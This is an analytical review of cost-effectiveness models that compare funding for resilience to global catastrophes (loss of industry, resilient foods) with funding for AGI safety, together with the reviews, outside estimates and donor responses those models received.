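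The number of safety researchers may be one source of these runs. In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues draw this number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and then divide by it. A bell curve with 90 at its 5th percentile and 1,000 at its 95th gives a negative number about 2% of the time. Draws just above zero produce extreme results. For example, each researcher in a community of five would count as 100 times as productive as one in a community of 500. Unless the simulation excludes such draws, a handful of them could inflate the mean. If the 2021 model had the same feature, the 0.2 would partly reflect the choice of distribution rather than anyone's view about AGI.

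But the confidence figure ignores how large the wins are, so it may not be the right measure for a donor. A cause that usually achieves little but occasionally prevents a catastrophe can be a good use of money. For Model 2's last dollar, confidence is 50%, meaning that preparation and AGI safety each do better in half the runs, but the ratio of means favors AGI safety by a factor of 20. Whether the last dollars of Sandberg's package are competitive therefore depends on how much weight one gives the extreme runs.

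The Oxford group may have faced the same difficulty. One reader, commenting on *Four quantitative models aggregation and final decision*, thought MIRI had not ranked first because the group started with a strong expectation that no organization could do so much good, and MIRI's estimate was too uncertain to change that expectation much. This is only one reader's interpretation, but discounting an estimate this way is reasonable when a few extreme runs dominate the average.

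### How many inputs would have to be wrong

Denkenberger and colleagues tested their conclusion by moving the inputs for preparation to the unfavorable ends of their ranges until AGI safety came out ahead. In Model 1, this took seven changes: a higher cost, a shorter lifetime, lower probabilities and smaller losses for both sizes of disaster, and a smaller share averted in the lesser one. Together they lowered the ratio of means from 5,000 to 0.72. In Model 2, changing the cost, the lifetime, the probability of a global loss and the share of that loss averted was enough to lower the ratio from 20 to 0.64. The researchers call the conclusion that a significant amount of money should go to preparation now "quite robust."

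One of the four values for Model 2 looks like a mistake. The paper gives the cost as $5 million, but that is the end of Sandberg's range ($5 million to $150 million) that favors preparation. The other three changes cut the average benefit to roughly a twentieth, which lowers the ratio from 20 to about 1. A cost of $5 million would raise it again, so the result of 0.64 suggests that the calculation actually used $150 million. The error matters to anyone repeating the test, because Model 2's result depended more on cost than on any other input.

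The test covers only the next dollar, where preparation starts far ahead. For the average and last dollars in Model 2, the ratio of means favors AGI safety even with the original inputs. The authors did not test the confidence figures. They expected that fewer unfavorable inputs would bring Model 1's confidence below 50%, since its range is so wide. They wrote the same of Model 2, but the sentence begins with "Conversely", and the fitted curves suggest they meant that more would be needed. In a typical run of Model 2, the next dollar for preparation does about 300 times as much good as one for AGI safety, so bringing confidence below 50% would take a larger change than the ratio of 20 implies.

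A larger gap is that they didn't vary the AGI inputs, reasoning that the Oxford group had already discussed those uncertainties. Going by the 2022 inputs, if AGI risk, the effect of doubling the work and the number of researchers each recruit brings in were all at the tops of their ranges, AGI safety would do about 28 times as much good per dollar. That would reverse Model 2's result with no change to the preparation inputs, but not Model 1's, which favors preparation by a factor of 5,000. The test therefore shows that the case for early spending holds despite several errors about preparation, but it didn't cover errors about AGI.

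### What readers made of the numbers

The reader who objected to "99%-100% confidence" in the 2019 draft by Denkenberger and colleagues accepted the numbers after the authors replied, as long as it was clear that they came from a model and were not a considered belief. The published paper attributes the 99–99+% confidence to the models rather than to the authors, and its abstract says that doubts about the model and the theory behind it would probably lower the figure.

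The exchange settled the wording but not how much lower the figure should be. For example, someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the model was no better than a coin toss would lower the 99% for the next dollar to about 89%, which is still a strong result. The same adjustment would lower Model 2's 76% for the average dollar to about 71%.

A reader on LessWrong wanted the basic argument put more plainly, and offered a version without a simulation. If people are willing to spend $3 billion on AI safety, the reader argued, they must value the world at $3 billion or more. Anything with a 1% chance of saving the world, such as preparation for a global loss of industry, is then worth at least $30 million. If each million spent on AI safety also matters less than the one before, some of the next money should go elsewhere. The reader agreed that such projects deserve at least 1%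 of the AI safety budget. The argument was welcomed in reply as a succinct case for spending some money on catastrophes other than AI.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes the 1% figure. By the averages in the previous section, preparing for a global loss of industry would save about 0.5% of far future potential in Model 1 and 0.004% in Model 2. If the whole future is worth $3 billion, those savings are worth about $14 million and a little over $100,000, less than the packages cost. These are minimum values, because spending $3 billion on AI safety would fall far short of guaranteeing survival, so the donors must value the future at far more than $3 billion. How much more depends on how much their money reduces the risk, and the shorter argument includes no estimate of that.

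## What reviewers and later evaluators made of the comparison

The fullest published criticism of the method concerns its second use, in a companion paper on resilient foods that appeared in February 2022, five months after the loss-of-industry paper. The companion paper considers a full-scale nuclear war and smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%. The mean cost of the research and planning is $80 million in a model based partly on a survey and $40 million in a model with Sandberg's inputs.

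The results for resilient foods were stronger than those for loss of industry. Denkenberger and colleagues reported 84% confidence using the survey model, and 93% using Sandberg's, that even the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than a dollar spent on AGI safety. For the next dollar, confidence was 98% and 99%. The ratio of means for the average dollar was 20 in the survey model and 10 in Sandberg's. Sandberg's inputs had given a ratio of only 0.2 for loss of industry.

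### The Unjournal reviews

The Unjournal, a project that organizes public reviews of research, chose the companion paper as its first subject. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, rated it 40 out of 100 overall. Anca Hanea, who studies probability and expert judgment at the University of Melbourne, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist at the Cascade Institute, gave it 65. All three scored its relevance to global priorities at 80 or higher.

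The overall scores are hard to compare. Hanea had never worked on catastrophic risk, and Janzwood considered himself unqualified to rate the methods. He also disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his doctoral committee. Bates examined the economics most closely and raised most of the objections.

Bates mainly objected that the paper never compares resilient foods with doing nothing. If the estimate for AGI safety were far too low, a mediocre project would look excellent by comparison, and if both projects did harm, the less harmful one would still rank higher. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that they also report an absolute benefit per dollar. They wrote that they had chosen AGI safety as the comparison to encourage more investment in resilient foods, not to redirect money from AGI safety. The objection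 also applies to the loss-of-industry paper's ratios, but not to its absolute estimates.

The two sides nearly agreed on the practical question, since Bates thought it premature to move money away from AI risk based on this paper alone. In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues had gone somewhat further on new funding. They put AGI safety funding at about $10 million a year and suggested that resilient foods should receive more than that in the near term.

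Bates also asked what companies would do without donors. In a 10% food shortfall, resilient foods would help poor people only if they were cheap to produce, but then a company could make large profits selling them and might develop them anyway. This worry applies less to loss of industry, because it is hard to see who would profit from a plan to relocate a city's residents.

### Returns, discounting and cost

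Bates was surprised that the authors had tested no alternative to logarithmic returns, since so much depends on that assumption. On Bates's reading, the money pays for inventing a food, so the spending has no benefit until it reaches $86 million, when the whole benefit arrives at once. The authors replied that early research is cheap and makes later work more likely to succeed.

That is a fair answer to the all-or-nothing picture, and it holds for loss of industry too. A government could use instructions for making farm tools even if nobody built the radio network. But it doesn't replace a test. If returns were flat, the next dollar would achieve only as much as the average one, and the ratio of means in Model 2 would fall from 20 to about 0.2. Resilient foods would still come out ahead under the same change.

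Economists usually discount benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. Bates noted that the paper discounts neither costs nor benefits, and thought most economics editors would reject it for that. The authors called this an important consideration for future work. The loss-of-industry calculation also omits discounting, but the effect of including it depends on what one discounts. At 3% a year, a benefit 500 years away keeps less than a millionth of its value, so discounting benefits would remove the long-term case for both causes.

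Discounting only the costs would favor AGI safety, because its researchers are paid over decades while most of the money for preparation is spent within a few years. A $6 million career spread evenly over 40 years would cost about $3.5 million in today's terms, making AGI safety about 1.7 times as cost-effective as it is without discounting. That change is too small to reverse either model's result for the next dollar.

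Bates had "extremely serious reservations" about the price. It seemed "prima facie absurd" to Bates that $86 million could avert about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, especially since the estimate appeared to include nothing for raw materials and to assume that food distribution would survive the war. (The paper's means for the share averted are 30% and 20%.) The authors explained that they had counted only spending before the disaster, but conceded that their cost estimate was probably low and said they had since raised it.

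This objection is at least as serious for loss of industry. In Model 1, a $30 million package averts 40% of the damage, even though the disaster would stop transport and communications that a nuclear winter might spare. Sandberg's figure of 3% for $50 million is much easier to defend.

### Who supplied the numbers

Bates described Sandberg's version of the model as effectively another survey whose only respondent was also an author. There was no obvious reason for one person to fill in every input, including those about agricultural research. Bates suspected that Sandberg already knew the survey results. The authors said they had not shown him the survey model's inputs, but accepted that people in such a small field may all be anchored on the same few early estimates.

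The survey was also small. ALLFED sent it to 32 researchers and eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED and that the wording of the questions could have biased answers toward resilient foods.

Both criticisms also apply to the loss-of-industry paper. Sandberg supplied its Model 2 as well, and the most influential input to its Model 1, the 13% loss from the smaller disaster, matches the result of the eight-person survey. The companion paper gives Sandberg's mean for the same input as 0.03%, so the 0.4% in the loss-of-industry paper was almost certainly a mistake.

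Bates was reluctant to treat agreement between the two resilient-food models as a sign of robustness, given how close the respondents were to one another. The two models hardly agree on loss of industry.

### Independence and the meaning of 84%

The model treats nuclear war and AGI as independent risks. Hanea asked whether some hidden factor might influence both, and the authors readily listed several. Militaries might build AI into nuclear command systems, for example, and a war could destroy the factories that make AI chips. They said modeling such links properly was beyond the paper's scope.

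Bates did not consider this a major limitation. It matters more for loss of industry, because a collapse would delay AGI and attackers could use AI to bring down a power grid.

Bates and Hanea also questioned how the authors expressed their certainty. Bates warned that counting how often one option wins can favor a poor project with very uncertain effects. The authors' robustness test has a related weakness, because it moves inputs only to the ends of the ranges they chose. For nuclear war, the lowest yearly probability tested was 0.0048%, and Bates saw no reason to rule out a lower one. Hanea added that nobody had tested the structure of the model.

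Janzwood thought a policymaker might mistake "84% confidence" for a frequency observed in an experiment, and suggested adding a plain phrase such as "high confidence". Readers could misread the 99+% in the loss-of-industry paper the same way.

### A mistake in the authors' reply

Bates had asked the authors to show that their AI model matched donors' actual reasons for funding AI safety. They responded with a comparison to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, estimating that its last dollar reduced existential risk at a rate of 0.05 basis points per $1 billion. (A basis point is 0.01%.) They gave the median benefit of resilient foods as about 2 in 10 billion per dollar, converted this to 500 basis points per $1 billion, and concluded that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective.

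The conversion is wrong. Multiplying 2 in 10 billion by $1 billion gives 20%, or 2,000 basis points, and the advantage over Open Philanthropy's last dollar would be 40,000-fold. The mistake may have arisen because the two numbers in the reply come from different models. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the paper's published ranges are about 630 basis points in the survey model and 1,550 in Sandberg's.

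$1 billion could not achieve either figure. Twenty percent is more than the 16% the authors assume for all existential risk over the next century. Even 5% is too high on Sandberg's inputs. A 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war over 75 years, with a 7% loss if it happens, gives an expected loss of 2.6%, and no amount of money could save more than that.

The rates make sense only for the first $40 million or $100 million. At 500 basis points per $1 billion, $100 million would save 0.5% of far future potential, and at 2,000 basis points it would save 2%. Even then, a donor would have to believe that Open Philanthropy had overlooked an opportunity at least 10,000 times better than its marginal grant. Much of that gap is more likely due to errors in the model.

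### Estimates by outsiders

Two people outside ALLFED recalculated the long-term benefit and got much lower numbers. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere put his own estimates into an earlier version of the resilient-food model. His confidence that the next dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than one spent on AI safety was about 50%, compared with the model's 95%. For $100 million it was 15% instead of 60%, although he said his real view was probably higher.

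Much of the disagreement was about how well preparation would work. The model assumed that spending $30 million to $200 million would avert 3% to 50% of the damage from a nuclear war. Sempere first assumed 0% to 5%, then raised the upper end to 15% after Denkenberger explained what the percentage meant. His budget ran as high as $50 billion because he pictured factories already running. He expected plans to partly fail, or to be ignored or forgotten. As a test, he imagined someone in 1980 who had $100 million and knew that a pandemic was coming. He doubted that this person could have improved the outcome of the COVID-19 pandemic by more than 10%.

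Denkenberger answered that governments had already spent billions on pandemics, whereas he could find no preparation for feeding people through a catastrophe lasting years. This explains why early funding might achieve more, but it doesn't show that institutions would remember and use a plan decades later. The same doubt applies to plans for a loss of industry. Sempere still judged the case for an organization in this area "relatively solid" but was less sure that ALLFED was the right one, partly because some of his colleagues doubted the quality of its work.

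In 2022, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities made a rough estimate of how much a $10 million to $100 million program of resilient-food trials would reduce existential risk from nuclear war. She spent about 10 hours on it, and another five to 10 after hearing from ALLFED. She multiplied three numbers: the existential risk from nuclear war this century (about 0.18%), the share of that risk that good food plans would remove (5–30%), and the chance that the trials would lead governments or philanthropists to have such plans (15–60%).

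She estimated that averting each 0.01% of existential risk would cost $260 million, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. She called the estimate extremely uncertain and gave it limited weight. It was about 100 times less favorable than ALLFED's figures. The largest source of the gap was the estimated long-term damage from a full-scale nuclear war, which she put at 0.12–2%, while ALLFED's survey produced a range of 1–90%.

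The estimates are easier to compare when expressed as the cost of lowering existential risk by one in a million, or of saving one millionth of far future potential. For the four authors' models, the table uses the logarithmic midpoint of each published range.

| Work | Cost per one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's inputs (2022) | $6,500 |
| Resilient foods, survey model (2022) | $16,000 |
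| Preparation for loss of industry, Model 1 (2021) | $29,000 |
| Preparation for loss of industry, Model 2 (2021) | $1.1 million |
| AGI safety (2022 version) | $2.2 million |
| Resilient-food trials, Buhl's estimate (2022) | $2.6 million |
| AGI safety (2021 version) | $5 million |

Buhl estimated that resilient foods are about as cost-effective as AGI safety. Nobody outside the author team appears to have made a similar estimate for loss of industry, but her doubts about long-term damage apply there too. If losing industry worldwide reduced far future potential by 1% instead of Sandberg's 7%, the next dollar spent on preparing for it would be about 3 times as cost-effective as AGI safety in Model 2, rather than 20 times.

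### Lives saved soon, and doubts about nuclear winter

CEARCH, a research group that looks for cost-effective causes, measured benefits in healthy years of life and ignored the distant future. Its *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimates that a $23 million trial of one resilient food would cut famine deaths in a sun-blocking catastrophe by 0.66%. Assuming that such a catastrophe has a 0.025% chance of happening each year and that the trial stays useful for about 17 years, the report estimates that the trial would be 14 times as cost-effective as a charity recommended by GiveWell. But that average depends heavily on a few very favorable outcomes, and the report puts the chance that the trial would do less good than the GiveWell charity at 53%.

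CEARCH's later report, *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, favors persuading governments to plan. It estimates that a $1 million campaign would avert 6,000 deaths on average, at about $170 per death, making it roughly 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Most of the benefit would come from distributing food, keeping trade open and adapting ordinary farming, and little from the novel foods featured in the companion paper.

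ALLFED objected that the report understated both the chance of a large nuclear war and the value of research. The report's author reran the cooling model for wars with more than 1,000 nuclear explosions, and cooling at the 75th percentile rose only from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. It rose to 3°C when he assumed that burning cities produce much more soot, so the result depended more on assumptions about soot than on the size of the war. CEARCH had earlier put the chance of nuclear winter after a large nuclear war at only 20%, and noted critics' view that slightly milder assumptions at each step lead to far milder effects.

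In the same discussion as ALLFED's comments, Vasco Grilo cut the estimate for the campaign from 33 times GiveWell's charities to about four times. His largest adjustment was a guess that the estimate would fall by another two-thirds, because it had already fallen by about 90% while he was reviewing it. He also cited a forecasting tournament in which the median expert's estimate works out to about a 0.004% yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war. The companion paper's survey model implies that nuclear war causes a yearly loss of about 0.25% of far future potential, about 60 times as much. The two measures differ because a war could do lasting damage without killing everyone, but that damage would have to be very large to explain the gap.

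The dispute over soot has no bearing on loss of industry, because an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm can do harm without blocking the sun. The dispute over the probability of nuclear war does matter, because the authors inferred the risk of a pulse from that probability.

### How donors responded

The donors the papers were meant to persuade have given modest sums to resilience work. According to Denkenberger, ALLFED's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is motivated by the long-term effects. Open Philanthropy granted about $3 million to a team at Penn State University for research on emergency food, a small fraction of the companion paper's $80 million package. CEARCH's author described ALLFED's core funding as modest but reliable, before the fund cut its support. Donors may have doubted the numbers, doubted ALLFED or preferred AI, so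 their choices are weak evidence of whether the argument is right.

### The comparison in 2026

Denkenberger returned to the question in July 2026, in the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, a post about a website that ranks philanthropists by how many lives their donations are expected to save. The site had classified ALLFED as disaster relief, and Denkenberger wanted it to give ALLFED a figure close to the one for AI safety. He acknowledged that outside analyses rated the two nearly equal, while his own papers strongly favored ALLFED.

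The site's author then had two AI models estimate ALLFED's cost-effectiveness. Starting from Buhl's figure, they assumed that a donation to a resilient-food organization would do a third as much good per dollar as her trials. That implies about $8 million per one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, compared with the site's estimate of $1.2 million for AI safety. Denkenberger replied that ALLFED had received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than Buhl's program, and that it was now planning cheaper trials, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

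He also argued that the relative value of the two causes had not changed much since 2021. The papers had assumed $3 billion for AI safety, but he expected the total to be far higher, especially counting the pay and stock options of safety staff at AI companies, which would lower the value of an additional dollar. He thought the war in Ukraine and the destabilizing effects of AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and that AI had made engineered pandemics more likely. But he granted that AGI now seems likely to arrive sooner, which could leave fewer years in which preparation is useful.

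Whether these changes cancel out depends on their size. Suppose AGI cuts the useful life of preparation from 20 years to five, reducing the benefit to a quarter of its original value. If the yearly risk of catastrophe has also doubled, the benefit is half its original value. Under logarithmic returns, expected spending on AI safety would then have to double, to $6 billion, to restore the original ratio. Over five years that is $1.2 billion a year, or 120 times the $10 million a year that the companion paper reported in 2022.

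Denkenberger gave no current total to compare with this, and the answer also depends on what one counts. The Impact List author values safety work inside AI companies at 30% of its cost, and at that rate the companies would have to spend $4 billion a year to supply the whole $1.2 billion. Denkenberger's conclusion could therefore be right, but he hasn't shown that it is. Denkenberger's list also leaves out the chance of an AI catastrophe itself. A donor who now puts that chance well above the model's roughly 5% should value AI safety proportionately more.

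The rise in pandemic risk matters more for loss of industry than for resilient foods, because a pandemic that keeps people away from work could shut down the electrical grid. Denkenberger thought ALLFED's pandemic work was probably even more cost-effective than its work on sun-blocking catastrophes, particularly for the long-term future. Neither CEARCH nor Buhl quantified this.
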